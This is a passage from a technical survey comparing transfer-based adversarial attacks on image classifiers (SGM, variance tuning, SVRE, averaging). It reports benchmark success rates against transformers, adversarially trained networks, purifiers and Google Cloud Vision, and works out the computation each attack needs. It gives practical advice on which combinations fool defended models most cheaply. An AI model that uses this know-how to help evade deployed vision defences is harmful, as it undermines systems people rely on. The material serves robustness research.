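Raising $\lambda$ increased transfer from both surrogates in the test, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121. With the penalty, PGD's success rate rose from 37.6% to 63.0% from DenseNet-201 to Inception v4, and from 9.8% to 29.8% from ResNet-34 to the adversarially trained Inception v3 (ens3). The penalty also improved SGM's transfer to most targets, even from ResNet-152, where SGM's interactions were already close to zero. From that surrogate, it raised SGM's success rate on SENet-154 from 74.3% to 80.3%.

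These experiments show that adding the penalty improves transfer, but they don't isolate interactions as the cause. By the formula for the average interaction, lowering interactions means raising $v(\Omega \setminus \{i\})$ and $v(\{i\})$ relative to $v(\Omega)$. The penalty therefore favors perturbations that still work when one region is missing, or when only one is present. To apply it, the attack computes gradients on many partly perturbed images, much as DI and SI use altered copies, and this variety could improve transfer by itself.

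Perturbations made with the penalty alone, without the loss $J$, also transferred moderately well. This is not very surprising, because $v$ contains the true class's score.

### Flat regions of the loss

An adversarial example lies in a flat region if the surrogate's loss stays high when the image changes slightly. Another network's loss may have a similar overall shape, with its peaks in slightly different places. An image in a flat region is then more likely than one on a narrow peak to have a high loss on both networks.

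The flatness explanation overlaps with the noise and interaction explanations. Averaging over noisy copies raises the loss across the whole neighbourhood, so it should find flatter regions while it removes noise. The sum of the approximate interactions is $\delta^\top H \delta$, the curvature of the loss along the perturbation. Zhang and colleagues include RAP, an attack that searches for flat regions, among the twelve methods that reduce interactions. Evidence for flatness therefore often supports the interaction explanation too.

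Flatness can mean either a small slope or a small curvature, and these can disagree. Take a classifier with two classes, where $z$ is the true class's score minus the other's, and measure slope and curvature with respect to $z$:

| Score difference $z$ | Size of the loss's slope | Curvature of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −5 | 0.99 | 0.007 |

The network confidently misclassifies the image at $z = -5$. Measured by curvature, the loss is much flatter there than at $z = 0$, but it is twice as steep.

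In the clearest causal test of slope, Ge and colleagues added an exact penalty on gradient size to I-FGSM, which raised transfer success from Inception v3 to Inception v4 by 11.4 points. Their full attack, PGN, did far better on the same pair, so most of its advantage probably comes from its momentum and its 20 neighbours. MEF's first place in the 2026 benchmark also supports flatness as an explanation, but MEF changes both what the attack optimises and where it computes its gradients.

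Other results show that flatness alone is not enough for good transfer. Averaging gradients smooths LeNet's loss as it does any other network's, but it barely improved transfer from LeNet, perhaps because a flat region of a poor surrogate's loss may be far from where the target's loss is high. Smoothing over a wider area didn't always improve transfer either.

In more recent tests, Niu and colleagues got better transfer by sampling neighbours mostly in the direction of increasing loss than by sampling equally in all directions. This suggests that transfer depends on how high the nearby loss is as well as how even it is.

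### Whether deeper surrogates transfer worse

The papers that introduced the variance-reduced attack and SGM seem to conflict on depth. Lei Wu and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples from deeper surrogates transfer less well, and advised attackers not to use deep models. Dongxian Wu and colleagues found that adversarial examples transfer better from surrogates with more skip connections. This held within a family, where the surrogates with more skip connections are also deeper, and between families, where DenseNets did better than ResNets.

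The choice of target explains part of the disagreement. Lei Wu and colleagues' main ImageNet test used ordinary gradients and VGG19 as the target. In that setting, Dongxian Wu and colleagues also found that the older attacks succeeded significantly less often with ResNet-152 as the surrogate than with ResNet-18. Against Inception v3, however, plain PGD showed hardly any trend with surrogate depth, and its success rates were between 22.8% and 26.6% for all five ResNets. Dongxian Wu and colleagues suspect that surrogates resemble targets of similar depth, so a shallow surrogate would resemble a shallow target such as VGG19.

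Lei Wu and colleagues write that other targets gave the same result as VGG19, but their figures for DenseNet-161 are an exception. Their five-step attack succeeded less often from ResNet-101 than from ResNet-18 against VGG13 (41.6% compared with 58.0%), but more often against DenseNet-161 (43.2% compared with 35.8%).

They also measured the size of ImageNet surrogates by the number of weights rather than depth, so a network with many layers can still count as small. DenseNet-121 has about 8 million weights, while ResNet-152 has about 60 million.

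Their test on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, varied depth more directly. FGSM examples from a network with no hidden layers succeeded on deeper networks 63% to 64% of the time, while those from a network with eight hidden layers succeeded on shallower ones only 29% to 31% of the time. But these were fully connected networks without shortcuts, so the result may not apply to ResNets.

The gradient used in the attack matters too. The next table shows ResNet-152's lead over ResNet-34 as a surrogate, calculated from Xin Wang and colleagues' success rates. Negative numbers mean that ResNet-34 did better.

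| Target | PGD | SGM | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | −11.1 points | −4.7 | −5.9 |
| DenseNet-201 | −1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| SENet-154 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 9.9 |
| Inception v3 | −3.4 | −1.3 | 11.3 |
| Inception v4 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | −1.6 | 3.5 | 11.5 |

Averaging improved ResNet-152's relative results on all six targets, and SGM did so on five. The same pattern appears in Lei Wu and colleagues' results, where averaging cut ResNet-34's lead on VGG19 from 6.2 points to 1.9 and increased ResNet-152's lead on DenseNet-121 from 1.0 to 4.9.

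This would follow from the noise explanation if deeper networks have noisier gradients. It also fits the interaction explanation, because PGD's interactions were more than twice as large on ResNet-152 as on ResNet-34. Neither explanation accounts for ResNet-34's remaining lead on VGG16, which may arise because ResNet-34 is more similar to a shallow target.

The claim that the number of skip connections itself improves transfer has less support. ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 both have 16 residual blocks, but with SGM at $\gamma = 0.5$, ResNet-34 did almost seven points better against Inception v3. It also did better than ResNet-101, which has 33 blocks.

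ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 use a different kind of block from ResNet-34, and Dongxian Wu and colleagues treat them as a separate family. Even within each family, networks with more skip connections also have more layers and weights, so these comparisons can't show which of the three improves transfer. The DenseNets have more skip connections than the ResNets and transferred better, but they also combine their features differently, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of skip connections either.

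## Independent comparisons on newer models and defences

Most of the success rates so far come from the papers that introduced the attacks, and each paper chose its own baselines, targets and number of steps. Three later benchmarks tested many attacks under common settings. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) and *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested SGM and variance tuning. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues also tested SVRE. Its first author, Xiaosen Wang, helped devise variance tuning, so the benchmark is not an independent test of that method.

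Li and colleagues ran attacks of 100 steps of size 1 on 5,000 images. They set the perturbation bound to 8, half the usual value, and repeated some tests at 16. They used ten networks as both surrogates and targets, including two recent convolutional networks (EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B) and four transformers. The paper reports the targets' accuracy on the adversarial examples. Since all ten networks classified the original images correctly, subtracting that accuracy from 100% gives the transfer success rate.

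Zhao and colleagues made adversarial examples from 5,000 images, using ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a perturbation bound of 16. They ran momentum attacks for 10 steps, and SGM and variance tuning for 50. Wang and colleagues used the same surrogate and bound but 1,000 images, and ran every attack for 10 steps. They added SGM to MI-FGSM, so their SGM results include momentum, whereas Zhao and colleagues' do not.

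### Undefended targets

In the 2026 benchmark, SGM and variance tuning both improved on momentum against every undefended target:

| Target | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | SGM with momentum | VMI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 36.5% | 57.9% | 73.2% | 70.8% |
| MobileNet v2 | 33.6% | 53.4% | 75.7% | 66.9% |
| Inception v3 | 17.7% | 37.4% | 45.9% | 57.3% |
| ViT | 7.5% | 14.5% | 18.9% | 31.9% |
| PiT | 11.7% | 22.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |
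| Visformer | 14.4% | 26.2% | 41.1% | 54.5% |
| Swin | 15.7% | 28.1% | 41.9% | 53.5% |

SGM did better than variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) on VGG16 and MobileNet v2, but worse on Inception v3 and all four transformers. Across all targets except the surrogate, including the five defended ones, MI-FGSM averaged 33.1%, SGM 42.1% and VMI-FGSM 48.8%. But VMI-FGSM computes about 21 gradients per step and SGM only one, so this lead doesn't show that VMI-FGSM is better for the same amount of computation.

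The later backward propagation attack (BPA) did much better than SGM, averaging 64.0% on the same twelve targets. It replaces the derivatives of ReLU and max-pooling with smoother ones, so that less of the gradient is lost during backpropagation.

Zhao and colleagues also found that variance tuning outperformed SGM on three undefended targets. SGM raised PGD's success rate from 72.7% to 83.0% on VGG19, from 43.6% to 55.4% on Inception v3 and from 21.2% to 31.8% on ViT-B. Variance tuning reached 92.5%, 67.1% and 35.9% on the same models, but it again used more computation, with five noisy copies per step.

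Their results for SGM on DenseNet-121 are unclear. One table lists a success rate of 90.3%, well above PGD's 79.6%, but another lists 79.1%. For the first table, they also modified the surrogate's forward pass, which might explain the difference. However, they made the same change for another attack, LinBP, and its success rate is 98.1% in both tables.

Newer convolutional networks are harder to fool than the VGG and Inception networks in the original papers, but easier than most transformers. When Li and colleagues combined SGM with several image transformations on ResNet-50, their examples fooled VGG19 97.3% of the time and Inception v3 92.1%. Success rates were lower on ConvNeXt-B (71.5%), EfficientNetV2-M (70.6%) and ViT-B (51.7%), all at a perturbation bound of 8.

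*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) likewise found that tests on convolutional networks alone overestimate transfer. It tested 12 attacks on 18 models of four types, and the ranking of the attacks changed. No single adversarial example fooled all the popular models.

### SGM on newer surrogates

Li and colleagues also ran SGM on surrogates that the 2020 paper didn't cover. These are average success rates on the other nine networks, with a bound of 8:

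| Surrogate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | SGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 12.21% | 17.58% | 27.44% |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 4.54% | 8.09% | 20.36% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 11.68% | 17.01% | 28.63% |
| ViT-B | 9.72% | 12.86% | 14.28% |
| DeiT-B | 9.72% | 14.73% | 12.96% |
| Swin-B | 5.19% | 8.64% | 9.45% |
| Mixer-B | 5.63% | 7.96% | 8.99% |

SGM added 15 to 17 points to I-FGSM on the convolutional surrogates but only 3 to 5 on the others. On DeiT-B, momentum alone did better.

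These results are still more favourable than those of Ming and colleagues, who kept SGM's original settings. Li and colleagues tuned each attack for each surrogate on 500 separate images. The difference in results supports the idea that the 2020 decay factors were too strong for some transformers, although the two studies also differ in other ways.

Li and colleagues tuned the attacks on the same ten networks, so they also tested them on 15 others, including larger transformers and newer convolutional networks. With ResNet-50 as the source model, SGM raised the misclassification rate on these 15 from 10.05% to 23.13%, so its benefit didn't depend on tuning on the targets.

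### Step counts, noisy copies and image quality

The number of steps can change the ranking of two attacks. Zhao and colleagues found that MI-FGSM and similar momentum attacks converged within 10 steps and could get worse after that, while SGM and other attacks that change the surrogate needed more steps. A comparison that runs every attack for the same number of steps can therefore underrate SGM at 10 steps or momentum attacks at 100.

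When Zhao and colleagues gave each attack a suitable number of steps, momentum and SGM performed almost equally on Inception v3 (55.8% against 55.4%) and ViT-B (31.4% against 31.8%), but SGM still led by 4.9 points on VGG19.

Despite those similar rates, the attacks differed in image quality. Zhao and colleagues measured peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is higher when the image has changed less. It was 28.1 decibels for PGD, 27.6 for SGM, 27.3 for variance tuning and 24.9 for momentum. These correspond to root mean square changes of about 10.0, 10.6, 11.0 and 14.6 per pixel value. As in the original SGM experiments, momentum changed the image considerably more than SGM under the same bound.

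A second measure, LPIPS, estimates how different two images look by comparing features inside a neural network, so lower scores are better. It gave a similar result, with scores of 0.175 for PGD, 0.180 for SGM, 0.200 for variance tuning and 0.290 for momentum. SGM therefore improved transfer with very little loss of image quality.

Variance tuning's ranking depends on how many copies each attack uses. In attacks from Inception v3 on ResNet-50, variance tuning with 20 copies beat random resizing and padding (DI) with one copy, by 68.6% to 65.4%, but DI reached 76.5% when it also used 20 copies. Zhao and colleagues group variance tuning with attacks that add random noise to the input, and their formula for this group computes gradients at the altered images. Their version may therefore be closer to plain averaging than to the 2021 algorithm.

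Li and colleagues tested the correction more directly by comparing variance tuning with an attack that only averaged gradients over copies with uniform noise, using the same number of gradient evaluations per step. The simpler attack transferred better on average across the ten surrogates, both with a per-pixel bound and with a bound on the overall size of the perturbation. They conclude that most of variance tuning's success may come from averaging rather than from the correction. Consistent with this, plain averaging also beat VMI-FGSM in Niu and colleagues' results.

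The targets' preprocessing matters less. Deployed classifiers usually resize and crop images before classifying them, but many attack papers leave this step out. Including it lowered I-FGSM's average success rate from 13.84% to 12.21% for adversarial examples made on ResNet-50.

### SVRE without a clear gain over the plain ensemble

Of the three benchmarks, only the one from 2026 includes SVRE. Wang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50, VGG16, MobileNet v2 and Inception v3 together, using momentum, and tested the examples on transformers and defences:

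| Target | Plain ensemble | SVRE |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | 32.2% | 31.5% |
| PiT | 52.6% | 49.7% |
| Visformer | 67.5% | 68.1% |
| Swin | 65.3% | 67.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 43.4% | 43.8% |
| HGD denoiser | 63.0% | 58.6% |
| Randomized smoothing | 31.4% | 31.1% |
| NRP purifier | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| DiffPure purifier | 20.6% | 17.4% |

SVRE averaged 51.4% on these nine targets, slightly below the plain ensemble's 52.2%, despite needing several times as many gradient evaluations. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the majority vote.

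Wang and colleagues conclude that methods such as SVRE outperform plain ensembles, but in their results on the nine unseen targets, only AdaEA did so, by 0.4 points. SMER averaged 51.7% and CWA 43.2%.

The choice of targets probably explains much of the contrast with the 2021 results. SVRE originally did well on held-out convolutional networks and adversarially trained Inception networks. The 2026 benchmark uses all four of its undefended convolutional networks as surrogates, so it has none left to serve as held-out targets. The benchmark therefore doesn't refute the earlier results, but it gives little reason to expect SVRE's gains to carry over to transformers or newer defences.

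As in the 2021 tests, adding surrogate models helped more than correcting their gradients. MI-FGSM's average success rate against the four transformers was 22.8% with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate and 54.4% with the plain ensemble.

### Adversarially trained targets

Transfer almost disappears on strongly adversarially trained networks, but the reported success rates can conceal this, because these networks also misclassify many unaltered images. Subtracting the accuracies that Zhao and colleagues report for unaltered images from 100% gives the error rates without an attack:

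| Defence | Error without an attack | PGD | MI-FGSM | SGM | Variance tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 22.2% | 22.1% | 22.6% | 22.7% | 22.8% |
| Adversarial training with feature denoising | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 19.1% |
| Adversarial training for an overall size limit | 23.0% | 61.2% | 64.9% | 62.2% | 63.3% |
| HGD denoiser | 2.0% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 94.5% | 97.8% |
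| NRP purifier | 9.8% | 78.9% | 49.4% | 83.1% | 80.5% |
| DiffPure purifier | 8.3% | 13.1% | 21.4% | 14.9% | 19.1% |
| PubDef | 4.6% | 48.7% | 60.8% | 65.8% | 79.1% |

On the first two networks, SGM and variance tuning raised the error rate by at most 0.6 percentage points, so the apparent success rate of about 20% consists almost entirely of mistakes the networks also make on unmodified images. The third network was trained against perturbations limited in overall size rather than per pixel, and every attack still fooled it often.

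The 2026 benchmark probably has the same problem. Success rates on its adversarially trained network were 39.7% for I-FGSM, 41.3% for SGM and 41.9% for VMI-FGSM. Such similar rates from different attacks suggest that the network would have misclassified most of the images counted as successes without any attack.

Li and colleagues got the same result with three newer adversarially trained networks (a ConvNeXt and two transformers). With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a bound of 8, these networks misclassified 4.4% of the I-FGSM examples and 4.7% of the SGM examples. The rate was only 8.0% when SGM was part of a much stronger attack on DeiT-B.

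Attackers can succeed more often by changing the surrogate. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, examples made on a strongly adversarially trained surrogate fooled the first network in the table 62.0% of the time. Wang and colleagues report a 70.8% success rate against their adversarially trained target with DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate so that its gradients point away from the data for the true class. Resistance to SGM and variance tuning on ordinary surrogates is therefore poor evidence that a network resists transfer attacks in general.

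*Defense That Attacks* (2025) generated adversarial examples from 2,000 ImageNet images with a perturbation bound of 16 and found that adversarially trained surrogates produced examples that transferred better. It used momentum with integrated gradients, not any of the three methods covered in this report.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) modelled the attacker's choice as a game. Allowing defended surrogates as well as undefended ones increased the expected loss of accuracy by a factor of 3.73 on CIFAR-10 and 2.15 on ImageNet.

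Adversarial training doesn't always make a better surrogate. Zhao and colleagues' strongly trained surrogate did slightly worse than ordinary PGD on undefended VGG19, at 68.7% against 72.7%.

### Purification and other defences

DiffPure cleans an image by adding random noise and then removing it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. It stopped most of the attacks in both benchmarks that tested it. In the 2026 benchmark, attack success rates were 8.7% for I-FGSM, 13.3% for MI-FGSM, 15.0% for SGM with momentum and 22.9% for VMI-FGSM.

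Zhao and colleagues suggest that DiffPure removes fine-grained perturbations well because it trains on fine-grained noise. It was much weaker against the smooth patterns that some generative attacks produce. CDA, which trains a network to produce perturbations, succeeded against DiffPure 62.0% of the time.

NRP had the opposite effect, reducing CDA's success rate to 3.9% but letting through 83.1% of the SGM examples and 80.5% of the variance-tuning examples. It is trained on perturbations that disrupt a network's features, so it may handle those better than the finer patterns from gradient attacks.

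The two benchmarks give very different results for HGD, another denoiser. The plain iterative attack succeeded 84.5% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' tests but 5.9% of the time in Wang and colleagues'. A likely reason is that the classifier behind the denoiser was more similar to the surrogate in Zhao and colleagues' tests. In the 2026 benchmark, SGM raised MI-FGSM's success rate against HGD from 17.9% to 25.3%, and variance tuning raised it to 47.5%.

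PubDef defends against transfer attacks by training a network on adversarial examples from 24 public models, chosen to represent the surrogates an attacker might use. SGM still fooled the network 65.8% of the time and variance tuning 79.1%, but both attacks used a perturbation bound of 16, four times the bound in PubDef's original tests.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose architecture and training data are unknown to the attacker. They counted any change in its top label as a success. PGD changed the label 55% of the time, SGM 60%, and momentum and variance tuning 61% each. With 100 images per attack, each rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the differences are too small to rank these attacks.

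None of the three benchmarks includes success rates on vision-language models, which process images and text together. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, is one of the 24 models used to train PubDef, but Zhao and colleagues did not test it as a target. Their results on image classifiers therefore do not show how well SGM, variance tuning or SVRE would transfer to multimodal systems.

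### Combining SGM with noisy gradients

The benchmarks don't pair SGM with variance tuning, or with Gaussian averaging alone. The closest test is by Li and colleagues, who added SGM to a combined attack. At every step, this attack adds uniform noise to the image, drops random patches of the perturbation, and resizes and shifts the image. It also uses momentum and looks ahead along the previous gradient.

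It computes only one gradient per step, but the momentum carries gradients from earlier noisy copies forward, so it partly averages over noise. With a bound of 16, the average success rates on the other networks were:

| Surrogate | SGM's gain over I-FGSM | Combined attack | Combined attack with SGM | SGM's gain over the combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 27.5 points | 84.70% | 87.43% | 2.7 points |
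| EfficientNetV2-M | 28.2 | 65.22% | 90.64% | 25.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 27.5 | 81.13% | 93.12% | 12.0 |
| ViT-B | 9.7 | 86.84% | 89.86% | 3.0 |
| DeiT-B | 5.7 | 79.32% | 91.21% | 11.9 |
| BEiT-B | 13.0 | 85.88% | 92.50% | 6.6 |
| Swin-B | 11.0 | 72.34% | 92.09% | 19.8 |
| Mixer-B | 8.3 | 78.01% | 86.33% | 8.3 |

On ResNet-50, the gains are clearly not additive. The combined attack leaves less room for improvement, but that explains only part of the drop in SGM's gain, because SGM eliminated 36% of I-FGSM's failures and only 18% of the combined attack's. Some of SGM's benefit on this surrogate must overlap with that of the other components.

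The noise may not be responsible. Adding one noisy copy per step to I-FGSM on ResNet-50 raised success only from 12.21% to 14.99% at a bound of 8, and resizing, shifting, dropped patches and momentum could also overlap with SGM. The earlier test by Xin Wang and colleagues can't isolate the effect of averaging either.

On DeiT-B and Swin-B, SGM added more to the combined attack than to I-FGSM, so the overlap on ResNet-50 doesn't extend to every surrogate. With a bound of 8, SGM also raised the combined attack's misclassification rate on the 15 additional targets, from 47.6% to 50.1% with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and from 51.3% to 68.1% with Swin-B.

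## What the attacks cost in computation

In the 2026 benchmark, VMI-FGSM transferred better than SGM on average, but it computed 21 gradients per step, while SGM computed one. Whether the better transfer justifies the 20 extra gradients depends on what else an attacker could do with that computation.

### Gradient evaluations per image

In these formulas, $T$ is the number of steps, $m$ the number of noisy copies, $N$ the number of neighbours, $K$ the number of surrogates and $M$ the number of inner steps in SVRE. The last column shows whether each count comes from a paper or was worked out here from the algorithm.

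| Attack and settings | Formula | Evaluations per image | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM or MI-FGSM, 10 steps | $T$ | 10 | Own arithmetic |
| SGM, 10 steps | $T$ | 10 | Own arithmetic |
| vr-IGSM, 5 steps, 20 copies | $Tm$ | 100 | Published |
| VMI-FGSM, 10 steps, 20 neighbours | $T(N+1)$ | 210 | Own arithmetic |
| PGN, 10 steps, 20 neighbours | $2TN$ | 400 | Own arithmetic |
| Plain ensemble of four, 10 steps | $TK$ | 40 | Published |
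| SVRE on the same four, 16 inner steps | $T(K+2M)$ | 360 | Published |

Dongxian Wu and colleagues write that SGM needs no extra computation, which is true of the attack itself but not of choosing $\gamma$. Trying ten values on 500 images with ten steps each takes 50,000 gradient evaluations, but the attacker does this only once per surrogate. VMI-FGSM uses 200 more evaluations per image than MI-FGSM, so its extra evaluations exceed 50,000 after 250 images.

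VMI-FGSM could skip sampling neighbours in its last step without changing its output, because those samples are used only to correct the following step. This would reduce the total from 210 gradient computations to 190.

### Storing SVRE's anchor gradients

According to Xiong and colleagues, SVRE takes $(2M+K)/K$ times as much computation as the plain ensemble. They set $M$ to four times $K$, so the ratio is nine for any number of surrogates.

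Each inner step computes the chosen surrogate's gradient twice, once at the inner image and once at the anchor. The anchor stays fixed for all 16 inner steps, so with four surrogates there are only four different anchor gradients, and the remaining anchor computations repeat them. An attacker could compute these four gradients once and store them.

If the ensemble averages losses, its gradient is the mean of the four stored gradients. Each outer step then needs four evaluations at the anchor and 16 in the inner loop, so ten steps need 200 instead of 360. If the ensemble averages logits, as in the experiments, its gradient must be computed separately, which adds four evaluations per step and brings the total to 240. The actual computation is slightly less, because both kinds of gradient can share the same forward passes. For a batch of 20 colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, the four stored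 gradients take up less than 0.1 GB.

Storing the gradients leaves the result unchanged only if the anchor gradient is the same each time it is computed. With DI, the attack may resize the image differently at each evaluation, so a stored gradient could come from a different resizing than the gradient it corrects.

Storing gradients also weakens the case for replacing the correction with the exact ensemble gradient at every inner point. That would take 640 evaluations, less than twice as many as SVRE as published, but about three times as many as SVRE with stored gradients.

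### Whether extra plain steps would do as well

Lei Wu and colleagues compared the plain attack with vr-IGSM, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, on 20 pairs of models. Each attack used 100 gradient evaluations. The plain attack took 100 steps of size 1, and vr-IGSM took five steps of size 5 with 20 noisy copies per step. Averaging raised the success rate by 19 to 33 percentage points on 18 of the pairs. It added only 4 to 6 points on the other two, which were between the two VGG networks, because the plain attack already succeeded there more than 90% of the time.

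Two of those pairs also appear in the paper's tests with five steps:

| Attack | Evaluations | DenseNet-121 to VGG13 | VGG13 to DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, 5 steps | 5 | 58.7% | 15.9% |
| MI-FGSM, 5 steps | 5 | 68.7% | 28.4% |
| I-FGSM, 100 steps | 100 | 62.2% | 24.1% |
| vr-IGSM, 5 steps | 100 | 82.2% | 49.2% |
| vr-IGSM with momentum, 5 steps | 100 | 86.7% | 60.9% |

The rows come from three experiments, each with its own random selection of images, so small differences between them mean little. In the momentum experiment, for example, vr-IGSM scored 80.3% and 44.7%, apparently with the same settings. The 3.5-point difference between five and 100 plain steps on the first pair could be partly chance.

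Momentum with five evaluations did better than 100 plain steps on both pairs. Easier images are unlikely to explain this, since vr-IGSM did worse in the momentum experiment. Plain steps are therefore a poor use of 100 evaluations and a weak baseline for judging averaging. MI-FGSM with 100 steps would be a stronger baseline, although in the 2023 benchmark by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, momentum attacks stopped improving after about ten steps.

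The plain attack's smaller steps are another difference. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of step size from that of averaging.

Lei Wu and colleagues also report ensemble results with 200 evaluations per surrogate for both attacks. They count an attack as successful only if the true class drops out of the target's five highest-scoring classes. Averaging raised the success rate by 12 to 40 percentage points. With ResNet-34, VGG16 and AlexNet as surrogates, the rate on ResNet-152 rose from 15.7% to 55.3%. These results are weaker evidence than the single-surrogate test that averaging helps when both attacks use equal computation, because the appendix lists unequal amounts for what the paper presents as the same experiment.

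#### SVRE and the plain ensemble

Xiong and colleagues gave the plain momentum ensemble more steps until it used as many evaluations as SVRE. Its success rate against the adversarially trained networks gradually fell as the number of evaluations rose, and at 360 evaluations (90 steps) it was far below SVRE's. Extra steps therefore can't explain SVRE's gain.

But an attacker can use extra evaluations in better ways, for example on SI's five scaled copies. Combining Xiong and colleagues' success rates with the evaluation counts gives this comparison, with four surrogates in each case:

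| Attack | Evaluations | Three adversarially trained networks | Nine other defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble with TI and DI | 40 | 83.10% | 76.99% |
| SVRE with TI and DI | 360 | 93.02% | 86.12% |
| Plain ensemble with SI, TI and DI | 200 | 94.37% | 89.82% |
| SVRE with SI, TI and DI | 1,800 | 97.38% | 93.59% |

Adding scaled copies (SI) to the plain ensemble worked better than adding SVRE and took little more than half as many evaluations. The same was true on held-out networks, where the plain ensemble with SI averaged 97.08% with 150 evaluations and SVRE without SI averaged 96.14% with 270. An attacker would therefore do better to add SI before SVRE.

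#### Variance tuning

Wang and He don't compare variance tuning with an attack that uses the same number of evaluations. Two of the later benchmarks include such a comparison, and variance tuning did worse than plain averaging in one and worse than random resizing in the other.

### How costs multiply

When an attack combines several of these methods, their costs multiply. With $c$ scaled copies of each image, variance tuning on an ensemble takes

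$$T \times K \times c \times (N+1)$$

evaluations. Wang and He's largest attack has ten steps, four surrogates, five scaled copies and 20 neighbours, which gives $10 \times 4 \times 5 \times 21 = 4{,}200$. Without variance tuning, it takes 200.

The figure of 4,200 is correct only if the attack also scales each neighbour in five ways, which the paper's algorithm doesn't specify. If the attack scales only the current image, each step needs 25 evaluations per surrogate and the total is 1,000.

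| Attack on four surrogates | Evaluations | Three adversarially trained networks | Nine defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 40 | 33.0% | – |
| VMI-FGSM | 840 | 60.4% | – |
| MI-FGSM with SI, TI and DI | 200 | 89.2% | 85.1% |
| VMI-FGSM with SI, TI and DI | 4,200 or 1,000 | 92.3% | 88.9% |
| VNI-FGSM with SI, TI and DI | 4,200 or 1,000 | 94.1% | 90.1% |

The three transformations add 160 evaluations to MI-FGSM and raise its average on the adversarially trained networks by 56 points. That is about 285 extra evaluations for each additional image that fools a target. Variance tuning then adds 3.1 points but takes up to 4,000 more evaluations. That is about 129,000 per additional success at the upper count and about 26,000 at the lower. Some increase is inevitable because the remaining images are the hardest, but this one is very large.

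Zhao, Mou and colleagues report a similar limit in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Ghost Samples*. Their attack, which is nearly the same as vr-IGSM, averages the gradient at the current image with those at 14 copies with added Gaussian noise, so ten steps take 150 gradient evaluations. They combined it with momentum, TI and DI, and then with SI or Admix, which needs 15 evaluations per step.

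| Attack on ResNet-50 | Evaluations | Six ordinary targets | Nine harder targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum, TI and DI | 10 | 89.5% | 55.3% |
| The same with SI | 50 | 95.8% | 74.4% |
| The same with Admix | 150 | 96.3% | 78.1% |
| The same with averaging | 150 | 96.9% | 80.8% |
| The same with SI and averaging | 750 | 96.3% | 81.8% |
| The same with Admix and averaging | 2,250 | 96.9% | 82.7% |

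The harder targets are two adversarially trained networks, four other defended models and three vision transformers. The last two counts are based on the assumption that the attack applies SI or Admix to every noisy copy.

On ordinary targets, adding Admix to averaging multiplied the computation by 15 without raising the success rate, and adding SI slightly lowered the success rate. On the harder targets, Admix raised the success rate by 1.9 points and SI raised it by 1 point.

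Averaging alone reached at most 88.1% on the ordinary targets with 150 evaluations. Momentum, TI and DI together did slightly better with only ten, so they are a better starting point for an attacker.

### Waiting time and memory

Two attacks with the same number of gradient evaluations can take very different amounts of time on one image, because a graphics processor can compute many gradients at once only if none of them depends on the result of another.

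The 20 noisy copies in vr-IGSM don't depend on one another, so they can all run in one batch. The neighbours in VMI-FGSM can too, and they can run alongside the gradient at the current image because the attack doesn't use the correction until the next step. In SVRE, each inner step starts from the image the previous one produced, so the inner steps have to run in sequence.

| Attack | Evaluations | Rounds in sequence | Most evaluations in one round |
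|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM, 100 steps | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| vr-IGSM, 5 steps | 100 | 5 | 20 |
| VMI-FGSM, 10 steps | 210 | 10 | 21 |
| PGN, 10 steps | 400 | 20 | 20 |
| Plain ensemble of four, 90 steps | 360 | 90 | 4 |
| SVRE on four surrogates, 10 steps | 360 | 170 | 4 |

SVRE takes one round for the ensemble gradient and 16 for the inner loop, and repeats this ten times, for a total of 170 rounds. Storing the anchor gradients only reduces the total to 160, because the attack can skip just the first inner round of each repetition, where the corrected gradient equals the ensemble gradient.

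With enough parallel hardware, vr-IGSM could attack one image up to 20 times faster than 100 steps of I-FGSM, although both require the same amount of computation. This takes more memory, because the processor has to hold the intermediate results for 20 copies of the image for the backward pass. An attacker with less memory can process the copies one at a time and keep a running sum of their gradients, which takes longer but gives the same average.

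An attacker with thousands of images can keep the processor fully occupied by processing many of them in parallel. SVRE's sequential inner loop then matters much less, and the running time depends mostly on the total number of evaluations.

### Measured run times

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* reports the time and memory that several ensemble attacks used on one Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, in batches of 20 images. Every attack used momentum and DI. NAMEA is the paper's own attack, and CSA uses 28 versions of four surrogates, saved at different points in their training.

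| Attack | Time per adversarial example | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.03 s | 4.5 GB |
| CWA | 0.05 s | 4.5 GB |
| AdaEA | 0.10 s | 22.1 GB |
| SVRE | 0.21 s | 10.2 GB |
| CSA | 0.51 s, after training the surrogates | 22.3 GB |
| SMER | 0.70 s | 6.1 GB |
| NAMEA | 0.91 s | 6.5 GB |

SVRE took about seven times as long as the plain ensemble. Because of rounding, the true ratio could be from 5.9 to 8.6, which is still below the nine that the formula gives. The difference could come from fixed overhead that both attacks share, or from code that avoids computing some of the repeated gradients.

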